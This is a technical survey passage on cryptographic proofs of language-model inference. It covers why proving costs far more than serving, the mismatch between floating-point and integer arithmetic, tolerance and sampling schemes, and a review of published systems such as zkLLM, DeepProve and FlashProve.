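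## Why proving costs many times more than running the model

By Sun and colleagues' operation count, proving a large matrix product adds about a thousandth to the work of computing it. Yet Solberg's prover takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, while ordinary serving software on the same GPU processes that many input tokens in 0.46 seconds. The count is correct, but it leaves out most of the proving time because it covers only the matrix products and treats every operation as equally fast.

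### Slow arithmetic

AI chips are fast because they contain circuits that multiply 8-bit or smaller numbers in bulk. Reading 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 131 trillion multiplications, one per weight per token, so doing it in 0.46 seconds means about 285 trillion multiplications a second. On the same GPU, after extensive tuning, Solberg measured 371 billion multiplications a second in the field from which Sable draws most of its random challenges, so each field multiplication takes about as long as 770 of the model's multiplications.

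A prover can avoid some of this. The numbers in an integer model are small, so a sumcheck starts from small entries. But each round replaces every pair of entries *a* and *b* with

$$a + r\,(b-a),$$

where *r* is the random challenge, and from then on the entries are as large as *r*. The table halves in every round, so the first round handles about as many entries as all the later ones together. Solberg's prover therefore does as much of the first round as it can in the small field and pays the full price only afterwards.

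zkLLM and zkGPT compute throughout in fields of roughly 2<sup>255</sup> elements, where one number fills several machine words. This is slow, but no value in the model can ever wrap around. Sable's prime is just under 2<sup>31</sup>, and a long dot product of 8-bit numbers can reach 2<sup>29</sup>. A small field like this is much faster, but the designer has to bound every intermediate value, and the prover has to prove some of those bounds with extra lookups.

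### Commitments and lookups

For a 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's prover works with commitments to 117 billion numbers. About 34 billion of them are the weights. The other 83 billion come from the run itself, about 20 million for every token. The prover has to encode these 83 billion with an error-correcting code that doubles the length of the data, then hash the result.

The provider commits to the weights once per model, but every proof opens that commitment at new random points, which requires the prover to go through all the weights again. This work is the same for a request of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand, so proving several requests together is more efficient. Proving four 4,096-token sequences together takes 2.74 times as long as proving one. Solberg attributes this to the shared weights, lookup tables and final opening, and to larger jobs keeping the GPU busier.

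A mixture-of-experts model saves less work for the prover than for the server. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, a tenth as many as the dense model Qwen3-32B, but its 4,096-token proof takes 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 for the dense model. At 16,384 tokens the gap is wider, at 266 seconds compared with 669, probably in part because the work of opening the weights is spread over more tokens.

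The same 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B contains 108 billion lookups, or 26 million per token. The model performs more than a thousand multiplications for every lookup, but each lookup takes far more computation to prove than a multiplication. Some of the lookups are for activation functions, and others are for rounding, which takes a chip almost no work.

In Solberg's profile of one layer, using an earlier version of the prover, the main proving pass took 0.9 seconds. Of that, 133 milliseconds went to checks on rounding and activation in the feed-forward part of the layer, 119 to softmax, and 100 to preparing the openings. Preparing data, such as rebuilding the recorded values and packing them into tables, took another 268 milliseconds. An operation count for matrix products includes none of this work.

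### Long contexts

The number of attention scores grows with the square of the length, and the prover has to prove an exponential for each. Solberg counts 108 billion lookups for one sequence of 4,096 tokens and 720 billion for one of 16,384. If one part of the count grows with the length *n* and the other with its square, these two figures give

$$L(n) \approx 2.04\times 10^{7}\, n + 1.44\times 10^{3}\, n^2 .$$

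The result agrees with Solberg's remark that attention is about half of the work at 16,384 tokens, though two measurements can't confirm the shape of a curve. The quadratic part makes up 22% of the lookups at 4,096 tokens and overtakes the linear part at about 14,000. Extrapolated to 131,072 tokens, which is 32 times as many as 4,096, the formula gives 255 times as many lookups.

| Part of the prover's work | Grows with |
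|---|---|
| Opening the weight commitment, moving the weights onto the chip | total parameters, once per proof |
| Rerunning the model to recover its intermediate values | active parameters × tokens |
| Committing to values outside attention, rounding, activation functions | tokens × layers × width of the layers |
| Attention scores and softmax | layers × attention heads × context length squared |

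The overhead doesn't have to rise with context length, because the computation for ordinary attention also grows with the square of that length. Relative to Sable's own integer engine, the overhead falls from 50 times at 4,096 tokens to 41 times at 16,384. Long contexts are a problem mainly because of the total computation and memory a proof needs.

### The memory limit

Adding processor cores doesn't necessarily make a proof much faster. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) timed the zkGPT prover on a machine with 192 cores. Proving 64 tokens of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine took to run the model on those tokens. With only 16 threads the proof took 160.5 seconds, so using twelve times as many threads saved just 8% of the time, because the extra threads mostly waited for data from main memory.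 Peak memory was 240.5 GB for 64 tokens and 532.4 GB for 256, far more than a GPU holds.

Sanjaya and colleagues attribute the overhead to building a single proof for the whole model, which requires the prover to have access to all the values at once. The Fiat–Shamir method also makes the work sequential. Each challenge is a hash of everything before it, so the prover can't start on one layer until it has finished proving the previous one in the chain.

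zkComposer cuts the model into groups of layers. The prover first runs the model and commits to the values at each boundary, and can then prove all the groups at the same time. The shared boundary commitments link the groups, much as in ZKTorch, and a verifier who checks every group's proof gets the same guarantee as from a single proof. With GPT-2 cut into 12 groups, the 64-token proof took 30.6 seconds instead of 147.7. The boundary commitments added only 1 to 3% to the prover's work, but cutting the model too finely makes proving slower again, and with 24 groups the proof took 43.3 seconds.

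A provider short of memory can prove the pieces one after another. For 256 tokens, this lowered peak memory from 532.4 GB to 66.0 GB but took 1.4 times as long. For 64 tokens, it lowered the peak from 240.5 GB to 31.9 GB and took almost twice as long. The pieces would then fit on a GPU, although Sanjaya and colleagues ran all their experiments on ordinary processors. Memory does not fully explain the overhead, since even a proving time of 30.6 seconds is more than 320 times as long as running the model.

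Solberg keeps a single proof but avoids storing the record of the run, which would fill several terabytes for 16,384 tokens. Sable saves only the values at layer boundaries and recomputes the other values in each layer when it needs them, three times in all. At 42 milliseconds per layer, this takes only about 8 of the 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and lets the job fit on one GPU. A 32,768-token sequence still ran out of memory on a 96 GB card. The large rounds of Sable's lookup proofs also use 83 to 88% of the card's memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic would hardly speed them up.

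### Overhead compared with what?

Prover overhead is a ratio, and it can change by a factor of several hundred depending on whether the denominator is based on prefill or decoding. In prefill, a chip fetches a block of weights from memory once and applies it to thousands of positions. In decoding, it fetches every active weight again for each new token and spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive.

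The prover covers the finished reply in one parallel pass, so it never has to decode. A token therefore takes about as much work to prove whether the user typed it or the model generated it. Solberg finds that proving time depends on the total length and hardly at all on how much of it is prompt. Similarly, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers, using FlashProve, found no measurable difference in speed between checking one reply token and checking all of them.

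Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 22.6 milliseconds per token. The table shows this per-token time divided by each of four baselines, calculated from Solberg's timings on the same GPU. SGLang is a widely used program for serving models, run here with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

| Baseline | Time per token | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill in SGLang | 0.11 ms | about 200 |
| Prefill in Sable's own integer engine | 0.32 ms | about 71 |
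| Decoding one request at a time in SGLang | 40 ms | about 0.6 |
| Decoding 64 requests together in SGLang, if each step took no longer | 0.63 ms | about 36 |

Proving a token therefore takes less time than generating one on a GPU that serves a single user. All large providers instead decode many requests together, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. The last row is therefore closer to real service, although it is calculated rather than measured.

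Solberg's published overheads, 41 to 50 times against the integer engine and about 90 times against SGLang, use yet another baseline, the time for prefill plus a handful of generated tokens. In SGLang, the 4,096-token prefill takes 0.46 seconds and the generated tokens take about 0.6, so well under 1% of the text accounts for more than half of the baseline time. With a longer reply, the same proof would have a much lower overhead without requiring any less computation.

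A slow baseline can also make a prover look more efficient than it is. Solberg gives an overhead of 17 for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B and 53 for the dense model Qwen3-32B at 4,096 tokens. Most of this threefold difference arises because Sable's engine is slow on mixture-of-experts models. Dividing the proving times by the overheads shows that the engine needed about 5.0 seconds to run the mixture-of-experts model and 2.3 seconds to run the dense one.

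FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times measures GPU time relative to prompt processing in vLLM, another serving program, so it is comparable to the first row of the table, not to Solberg's headline numbers.

Some older estimates of the overhead don't match the timings behind them. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) benchmarked six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks without attention, and estimated that proving takes about 1,000 times as much computation as running the network. But for the small network in their example, they give about 0.008 seconds for the forward pass and 0.6 seconds to prove it by the method of zkCNN, an earlier system for image-recognition networks. That is a ratio of 75, as noze notes in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. When noze recalculated the paper's cost equations, the absolute values differed by a factor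 of ten, but the ratio was again 75.

The figure of 1,000 should therefore not be used as evidence. The figure of 75 falls within the same range as FlashProve's result but does not confirm it, because a result for a small perceptron is very weak evidence about a language model with 400 billion parameters. The paper is also older than its May 2026 date on a public cryptography archive suggests, since it was first published more than three years earlier.

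### Proving one request in a thousand

Suppose a service runs on *G* GPUs and the provider proves a fraction *q* of its requests at overhead *k*. If the requests are of similar size, the provider needs

$$q\,k\,G$$

additional GPUs. With 1,000 GPUs and an overhead of 80, proving every request takes 80,000 more, which no provider would pay for. Proving one request in a thousand takes 80 more, or 8% of the fleet.

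The formula assumes that *k* is the overhead relative to all the computation the fleet does. If 80 is instead the overhead relative to prefill, and 300 GPUs could prefill all the prompts and replies once, proving every request would take 24,000 extra GPUs, and proving one in a thousand would take 24.

Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. A service with a million such requests a day would spend $64,000 a day to prove them all, or $64 to prove one in a thousand. These figures are for proofs that are not zero-knowledge. Sampling doesn't make any individual proof faster, and it can deter cheating on the other requests only if the provider can't tell in advance which ones it will have to prove.

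At zkGPT's overhead of 1,560, proving even one request in a thousand would more than double the fleet. At an overhead of 500,000, proving the same share would take 500,000 extra GPUs, far too many for sampling to make the proofs affordable.

### The judgement that proofs are impractical

The 500,000 figure comes from AI governance literature. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about that much and would also expose the model's architecture. Shavit had similarly concluded earlier that such methods cannot efficiently handle long sequences of weight updates on models with billions of parameters.

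*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) is a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. It rates proofs of inference "Requires R&D", the third of four steps from deployable to speculative. This rating means that foundational research exists but key components are missing, which Ansari equates with a timeline of roughly 5 to 10 years. Ansari adopts the more pessimistic position where sources disagree and assumes attackers exist where sources don't discuss them. A second rater repeated seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

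Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that the impracticality is "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental", meaning that it comes from current designs. There is now good evidence for this in the case of inference. According to Infobae's summary of Anthropic's technical report, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same 400-billion-parameter model that FlashProve uses. FlashProve's reported speed is about 110 tokens a second, which works out to about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. The two systems may not have run on the same hardware, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a more than 5,000-fold difference.

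Much of the computation in a zero-knowledge proof goes toward its strong guarantees, so weakening them can reduce proving time much further. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof of one Llama-2-7B inference. Its proposed protocol commits to the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and opens a few of the values along a path through the network. But the protocol's security rests on separability assumptions instead of cryptographic ones, and the proof contains the actual weights along the path, which the owner of a closed model would not want to publish.

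The figures in this dispute refer to different things. Baker and colleagues' figure of 500,000 is an estimate for training, which includes backward passes and weight updates that inference doesn't, so it isn't an argument against proving replies. FlashProve's figure of 70 to 95 was measured, but only for inference on short contexts, so it doesn't refute an estimate about training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to verify training at an overhead of a few percent, but that figure is also an estimate, and it counts only the work added to the training run, not the work of making the proofs.

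Ansari's "Requires R&D" rating measures readiness, and no particular overhead would determine it. The rating predates FlashProve by less than eight weeks. For short contexts and greedy decoding, the next better rating, "near-term", now seems a closer fit, since Ansari defines it as technology that exists but still needs integration or scaling up. The original rating still seems fair for the long conversations that providers serve every day.

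## The gap between the arithmetic proved and the arithmetic served

A model has to be converted to integers before anyone can prove its output, so the computation a provider can prove differs slightly from the floating-point one that produced the reply. The difference is often large enough that an honest provider can't prove its own reply.

### Why floating-point sums depend on their order

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in 2.56 × 10<sup>2</sup>. The numbers inside a language model vary widely in size, and this format gives all of them about the same relative precision. With plain integers, developers have to choose a scale for each group of numbers, and a scale that fits the largest value may round the smallest ones to zero. Floating point is also the simplest format for serving models, because developers train them in it and GPUs have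 fast circuits for it.

The drawback is that almost every operation rounds its result. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a GPU adds 256, 1 and 1 in BF16. If it starts from the left, 256 + 1 is 257, which lies halfway between two available numbers and rounds to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258:

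$$(256+1)+1=256,\qquad 256+(1+1)=258.$$

GPUs usually keep long sums in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, where the same thing happens at 16,777,216 instead of 256.

A typical entry of a matrix product in Qwen2.5-32B is a sum of 5,120 terms. A GPU splits such sums among many threads and combines the partial results. Solberg notes that the result depends on the GPU program, the shape of the batch and the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other customers are using the service.

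A proof over a finite field doesn't allow for small numerical differences. If a matrix entry is 256 and the correct value is 258, the sumcheck fails just as it would for a forgery. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe exact arithmetic as a structural requirement of these proof systems.

### Turning a model into integers

Sable is a useful example because Solberg defines every step of its integer model. Suppose a row of activations (the numbers passing through the model) contains 300, −1000 and 40. The rule is to divide the row by the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127. Here that is 8, and the rounded results are 38, −125 and 5. With weights of 2, −1 and 3, the sum of products is

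$$38\cdot 2+(-125)\cdot(-1)+5\cdot 3=216,$$

and multiplying by 8 gives 1,728. The original row would have given 1,720. The conversion has introduced an error, but a fixed one that every machine reproduces.

Each row of activations and each column of weights has its own scale, so every term in a sum shares the same combined scale. The GPU can add the products as whole numbers, in any order, and apply the scale once at the end.

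Lookup tables replace the exponential and the other smooth nonlinear functions. Different computers can produce different last digits for an exponential, so the conversion program uses 60-digit arithmetic to recompute any table entry close to a rounding boundary. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the model outputs the one with the lower vocabulary index. Every operation then has exactly one valid output, unlike the softmax in zkLLM, where the prover can sometimes choose between two valid outputs.

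FlashProve also replaces the model with an integer function that uses tables. It starts from a version of Llama 4 Maverick whose weights a third party had already compressed to 4 bits. According to noze, the company Attestable describes its system's integer quantisation of matrix multiplications as a temporary limitation.

These conversions change the model noticeably. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the highest score to the same token as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

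A disagreement between the floating-point and integer models matters most when the model is generating text. Suppose it is writing a recipe, and in floating point the next word "add" scores 14.02 and "stir" scores 14.01. If the integer model scores them 14.00 and 14.01, it picks "stir" instead. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so this small error may soon leave the two recipes with little in common.

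### The test on 192 stored replies

Anthropic's researchers tested whether replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the output of FlashProve's integer model. Ticong, citing the system's technical documentation, reports that none of 192 stored replies matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position.

The researchers scored the replies without putting them through full cryptographic verification. This matters little for a negative result, because if a token isn't the integer model's top-ranked token, no one can prove that it is with a sound proof system. But the result depends on the scoring program computing the same integer model as the prover.

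A single mismatch makes a reply fail, so the test doesn't show that the two models usually disagree. When the integer model scores a stored reply, it receives the reply's actual tokens at each position, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later positions as it could if the model were generating a new reply.

The WikiText-2 figures make the result unsurprising. If the models disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, the chance that a reply of *n* tokens matched throughout would be

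$$(1-0.068)^n,$$

which is about 3% for 50 tokens and 0.09% for 100. Among 192 replies of 100 tokens, one would expect 0.2 complete matches. This is only a rough guide, because disagreements tend to cluster and a model's own text is usually easier to predict than an encyclopedia. Ticong doesn't give the length of the replies, or say whether the floating-point model chose its tokens greedily. If it sampled them at random, some of the mismatches would have come from the sampling and not from the arithmetic.

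Under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks only the token that follows a given stretch of text. If the WikiText-2 rates applied, an honest floating-point service would fail this check about 7 to 9% of the time. A customer therefore couldn't treat a missing proof as evidence that the provider had substituted another model, and a provider that had done so could blame rounding.

Failures to prove a reply can also leak information, because whether an honest provider can prove it depends on hidden numbers inside the model. According to *FlashProve-Next*, however rare these failures are, an observer who sends enough requests could learn something that a zero-knowledge proof is supposed to hide.

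### Serving the integer model

The most direct solution is for the provider to generate its replies with the integer model. The proof then covers the computation that produced each reply and needs no tolerance.

The effect on speed depends on the workload. When Solberg generated text for one request at a time, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B was as fast as an 8-bit floating-point version and 30% faster than BF16, because the GPU spent most of its time reading weights. With 32 requests at once, the integer version generated text at 79% of the 8-bit floating-point rate. Prompt processing took 2.7 times as long, partly because Solberg's program handles only two sequences at a time during that stage.

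Customers also get a less accurate model. Sable's Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity on WikiText-2 than the BF16 original, compared with 0.7% higher for the 8-bit floating-point version. About a third of the 8.3% increase comes from using 8-bit numbers for the queries and keys, which attention compares to decide how much each position draws on the others. Using wider numbers would remove that third, but Solberg estimates that proving would take 30 to 68% longer.

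The effect on practical tasks may be smaller. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg notes that FlashProve's researchers ran no such benchmarks, so there is no comparable evidence of how much accuracy their 400-billion-parameter model loses.

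To serve the integer version, a provider would have to test, advertise and support it as a model in its own right. If the provider used it only for requests it expected to prove, the proofs would be valid but would not apply to the model most customers get.

### Accepting near misses

A provider that wants to keep serving in floating point can prove a weaker statement. Write *z<sub>t</sub>*(*j*) for the integer model's score for token *j* at position *t*. Instead of requiring the reply's token *y<sub>t</sub>* to have the highest score, a simple tolerant rule requires only that

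$$\max_j z_t(j)-z_t(y_t)\le \delta,$$

where *δ* is a published limit. FlashProve has an optional policy of this general kind, which checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion than greedy choice. Proving it needs little extra computation, since the prover already has to compare the scores.

This tolerance weakens the claim that a proof supports. Suppose a customer asks about a mushroom, and the model scores "edible" at 14.0 and "poisonous" at 13.8. With a limit of 0.5, the provider can return either answer with a valid proof. If ten positions in a reply each allow two tokens, the provider can choose among roughly a thousand replies. Ticong points out that acceptance under FlashProve's looser policy depends on the configured limits and doesn't establish how the text was generated, so a smaller model or a person could have written it.

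The limit also has to cover the whole difference between the floating-point model and its integer version, not just rounding noise, and this difference may be larger than the changes a customer wants to detect. In Solberg's measurements, the 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B is much closer to the BF16 original than the integer version is. A limit loose enough to accept most BF16 replies would therefore probably accept most replies from the 8-bit version too, even if the provider had advertised BF16. The problem may be milder for FlashProve, whose integer model agrees with its original more often than Sable's does, but a customer would need to see test results for the particular limit.

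Tolerances work better when the checker can see the model's internal values, which contain far more information than the choice of a token. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a network in which other participants rerun the model over the finished reply and compare its internal values with those the original machine reported. They set the thresholds by experiment on real hardware so that ordinary floating-point differences pass. They put the cost of checking at about 1% of the cost of the original inference, because the rerun processes all the tokens in parallel.

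*TOPLOC* (2025) fingerprints the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. In its evaluations, it detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with no false positives or false negatives, even across different types of GPU and different orders of arithmetic. This is good evidence that floating-point noise is small compared with the effect of a substitution. But in both *TOPLOC* and *VeriLLM*, the checker reruns the model and so needs the weights, which means customers of a closed model can't run the check. *VeriLLM* also relies on an honest majority among the network's checkers.

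### Proving floating-point operations

A provider could instead prove the floating-point computation itself. Each addition follows a rule (align the exponents, add, round) that a prover can express in a finite field. The difficulty is the number of roundings. If every multiplication and addition needed even one lookup for its rounding, a proof like Sable's would need more than a thousand times as many lookups as it does. The prover would also need to know the order in which the GPU added the terms.

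Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around this for training. The company training the model would fix the order of its GPU operations so that a rerun gives bit-for-bit the same result. At every training step, it would publish hashes that commit it to six tables of intermediate values per layer. If an auditor challenged a step, the company would reload the stored weights and rerun that step on its GPUs. It would then pass the intermediate values, as hidden inputs, to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly.

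The program checks that the values match the published hashes, then checks a random sample of the operations that produced them. Special components handle BF16 and FP32 arithmetic directly, and lookup tables cover functions such as activations. A BF16 number has only 65,536 possible bit patterns, so a table for a function of one BF16 input is fairly small. The virtual machine never repeats the whole training step, so the number of rounding operations to prove stays manageable.

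Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The design covers dense models, not mixture-of-experts models.

The best-supported part of the estimate is the overhead of fixing the order of operations, which was 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. Larger models are harder to run this way because when several GPUs share the work of a single layer, they must add up their partial results, and the existing deterministic settings for this reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new GPU software to avoid that loss.

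They also say that the gap between integer and floating-point arithmetic is acceptable for inference but not for training, where the goal is to prove that particular GPU operations took place. There is some justification for this distinction, because an integer version of a training run would end with different weights, so a proof about it would not cover the model the company trained. In inference, the provider can deliver the integer model's reply.

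The remark therefore holds for a provider that serves the integer model, but not for one that serves floating-point replies and wants to prove them afterwards. An auditor who asks whether a stored reply came from the committed model is also asking what the GPUs computed. An exact proof about the integer model could not have confirmed any of the 192 replies in full.

*FlashProve-Next* describes a system for native floating-point inference that applies a tolerance to each operation. The serving program runs as usual while additional code records its intermediate values. After the reply is finished, the prover selects random blocks of the computation and compares each block's output with a reference result calculated from its recorded inputs. Those inputs already include the rounding errors from earlier layers, so the tolerance has to cover only the rounding of one operation. In tests on five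 models, the tolerances rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix and expert-layer computation.

Even under a limit this tight, a provider can skip positions that receive very little attention, because the effect is no larger than rounding. On Qwen3-4B, with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of context, a provider that knew exactly which positions to skip could have avoided 34 to 55% of the computation if the proof checked only the attention outputs.

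The default settings also tolerate violations in just under half of the computational work and just under half of the generated tokens. Lowering both thresholds to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. These are an independent researcher's own results. The largest model with a complete timed proof in the paper's summary has only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Random sampling

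Chat services usually sample tokens at random, so even a provider that served the integer model would need a proof that covers the sampling. FlashProve doesn't check sampling. A greedy check, which accepts only the most likely token at each step, would reject an honest reply as soon as the sampling picked a different one. If the proof showed only that each token had some chance of being selected, the provider could choose almost any plausible reply.

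Committed randomness, such as the seed in Sable's statement, solves this by fixing every draw in advance. Hashing the seed with the position *t* gives a number *u<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 2<sup>30</sup> − 1. The score of each token becomes a whole-number weight,

$$p_j=\mathrm{round}\!\left(2^{12}\,e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}\right),$$

where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The prover lays the weights end to end and finds where the random number falls. If *Z* is the sum of the weights and *w* is *u<sub>t</sub>Z*/2<sup>30</sup> rounded down, the next token is the only *y* for which

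$$\sum_{j<y}p_j\le w<\sum_{j\le y}p_j .$$

Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. Their weights are 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which add up to 6,157. If *u<sub>t</sub>* is 70% of the way through its range, *w* is 4,309. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the second token is the only one the provider can prove. A token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the most likely token gets a weight of zero, so the model never produces it.

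Sable's seed depends on a number from the customer, which stops the provider from searching for a convenient seed. But if the model is open-weight, the customer can search instead, by running it privately with many numbers until it produces an embarrassing reply and then requesting a proof of that reply. Adding a number from the provider would prevent this, but the provider must commit to that number before seeing the request, or it could do the searching itself. *FlashProve-Next* combines numbers from both sides and explicitly excludes a provider's search over its own number from its guarantees.

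Even with committed randomness, the proved and served models can produce different tokens, and sampling can make this more frequent. Greedy decoding changes only when the top two scores are nearly tied, but any change in the scores moves the boundaries between sampled tokens. In the example, the first token covers 66.5% of the range. If floating-point arithmetic gave 66.0% instead, the two models would choose different tokens in about one draw in 200. At that rate, a 500-token reply would match throughout only about 8% of the time, even with the same seed.

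## What had been proved by the summer of 2026

By the summer of 2026, researchers had published proofs of complete forward passes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Some had worked on much larger models but had mostly timed single components. The only evidence that anyone proved a 400-billion-parameter model before FlashProve is a figure Anthropic gave for an earlier system.

### Two systems from 2024

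ZKML, presented at the EuroSys conference in 2024, turns a neural network into a circuit, a long list of simple equations for a general-purpose proof system. Its most demanding test was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Chen and colleagues later ran ZKML on their own server, where one GPT-2 proof took 3,601 seconds (about an hour) to generate and 19 seconds to check. Qu and colleagues' system, zkGPT, proves GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds, which they say is nearly 185 times faster than ZKML. Those figures imply that ZKML took no more than about 77 minutes in their tests, a rough check on the one-hour result.

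An hour was a reasonable time for a general-purpose tool. Chen and colleagues reported that ezkl, a rival tool, took 966 seconds to prove inference for a toy language model with one million parameters.

In the same year, Sun and colleagues used zkLLM to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kB. This took a quarter as long as ZKML's proof of GPT-2, though the model was about 110 times the size. Unlike ZKML, zkLLM uses protocols designed for transformers and runs on a GPU. Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, but 13 billion parameters still seems to be the record for a complete proof in a peer-reviewed paper.

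Sun and colleagues claim that zkLLM proves the entire inference process, but *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) says that zkLLM "focuses exclusively on specific components of the inference pipeline", such as softmax. That may be because zkLLM's new protocols are for softmax and lookups, but Gailly and colleagues also have a competing system and claim to be first.

### Complete proofs from 2025 and 2026

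The general-purpose approach improved with ZKTorch, which Chen and colleagues tested on a server with 64 processor threads and 4 TB of memory. Proving GPT-2 inference took 599 seconds, six times faster than ZKML on the same machine. Proving two tokens of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, took 1,397.5 seconds. Proving one token of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 2,645.5 seconds, or 44 minutes, and produced a 22.85 MB proof.

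Converting the models to integers did little harm to their accuracy in these tests. GPT-J scored 43.5 on a standard measure of summary quality, compared with 43.0 for the reference version, and the language model BERT scored 90.1% on question answering, compared with 90.9%. The Llama 2 proof took 100 seconds to check, almost certainly far longer than the same server would need to run the model on one token. Such a proof is useful to a verifier who isn't allowed to have the weights, but it doesn't save computation.

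The company Polyhedra (2025) reported a faster proving time for a model of similar size. Its compiler zkPyTorch, announced in March 2025, converts a model written in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks, into a circuit for Polyhedra's own prover. The company reported about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a single processor core, and 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters.

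As noze points out, the preprint behind these numbers doesn't describe an experimental setup and hasn't appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. At a constant 150 seconds per token, proving a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours on one core. But nobody has shown that the rate is constant, and provers normally need less time per token on longer texts.

Qu and colleagues returned to a small model, GPT-2, and focused on speed. They merged some of the constraints in the non-linear layers to reduce the number the prover had to handle, and rearranged the circuit so that more of the work could run in parallel. Their peer-reviewed paper, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, reports a GPT-2 proof in under 25 seconds.

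DeepProve proves every token generated in response to a prompt. Gailly and colleagues describe it as the first system to do this efficiently, and describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. A circuit that imitated token-by-token generation would either grow with the square of the reply's length or need to simulate computer memory. DeepProve avoids both by certifying the finished sequence, much as Sable does with its single parallel pass.

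DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. The CCS security conference accepted the paper for 2026. The abstract doesn't specify which Gemma 3 model was used. Google released Gemma 3 in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so 86 tokens a minute could be modest or impressive depending on the model's size.

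Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, dates its first GPT-2 proof to 2025 and says support for Gemma 3 followed soon afterwards. Its public repository, *DeepProve*, also lists Llama 2 as a working model and says that the proof runs from the prompt's tokens to the choice of the highest-scoring next token, so it covers greedy decoding. The repository's claim of "sublinear proving time in model size" is hard to believe, because the prover has to run the model and open a commitment to all its weights, and both take longer as the model grows.

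### Single components and projections

The largest model named in these papers is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Wang rewrote it in integer arithmetic as ZK-DeepSeek, which increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB, and ran it on a desktop by loading one layer at a time. Wang calls the result "fully SNARK-verifiable", but timed only separate components, each on an input of 24 tokens.

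| Component of DeepSeek-V3 | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Looking up the input tokens | 4,823 s |
| Normalisation before attention | 9,941 s |
| Encoding token positions in the queries | 19,275 s |
| Softmax in attention | 39,456 s |
| Selecting the experts | 2,447 s |
| One matrix product, 24 × 7,168 by 7,168 × 512 | 204,138 s |

Proving the matrix product took more than two days. Nearly all of that time, about 195,000 seconds, went into proofs about the weight matrix. Wang says the prover can reuse these proofs for later requests. With reuse, proving the same product would take about 9,200 seconds.

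However, reuse seems to conflict with the system's security argument. The check combines the matrix entries using powers of a random number *z*, so a reusable proof needs the same *z* every time. A prover who knows *z* in advance could construct a wrong product that still passes, as with the forged row in Freivalds' check.

Even with safe reuse, preparing every weight in the model would take this computer about 1,100 years at the rate measured in the test. The matrix tested has about 3.7 million weights, about 1/183,000 of the model's total. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster, but a thousandfold improvement would still leave more than a year of preparation. The conclusion that verifiable AI is "already within reach" goes well beyond these measurements.

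The experiments show that Wang's method can handle the selection of experts, a component that dense models lack. They also show that merging proofs by recursion keeps the proof for each component to 32 to 36 kB and the time to check it to about a third of a second, even for the matrix product that took two days to prove.

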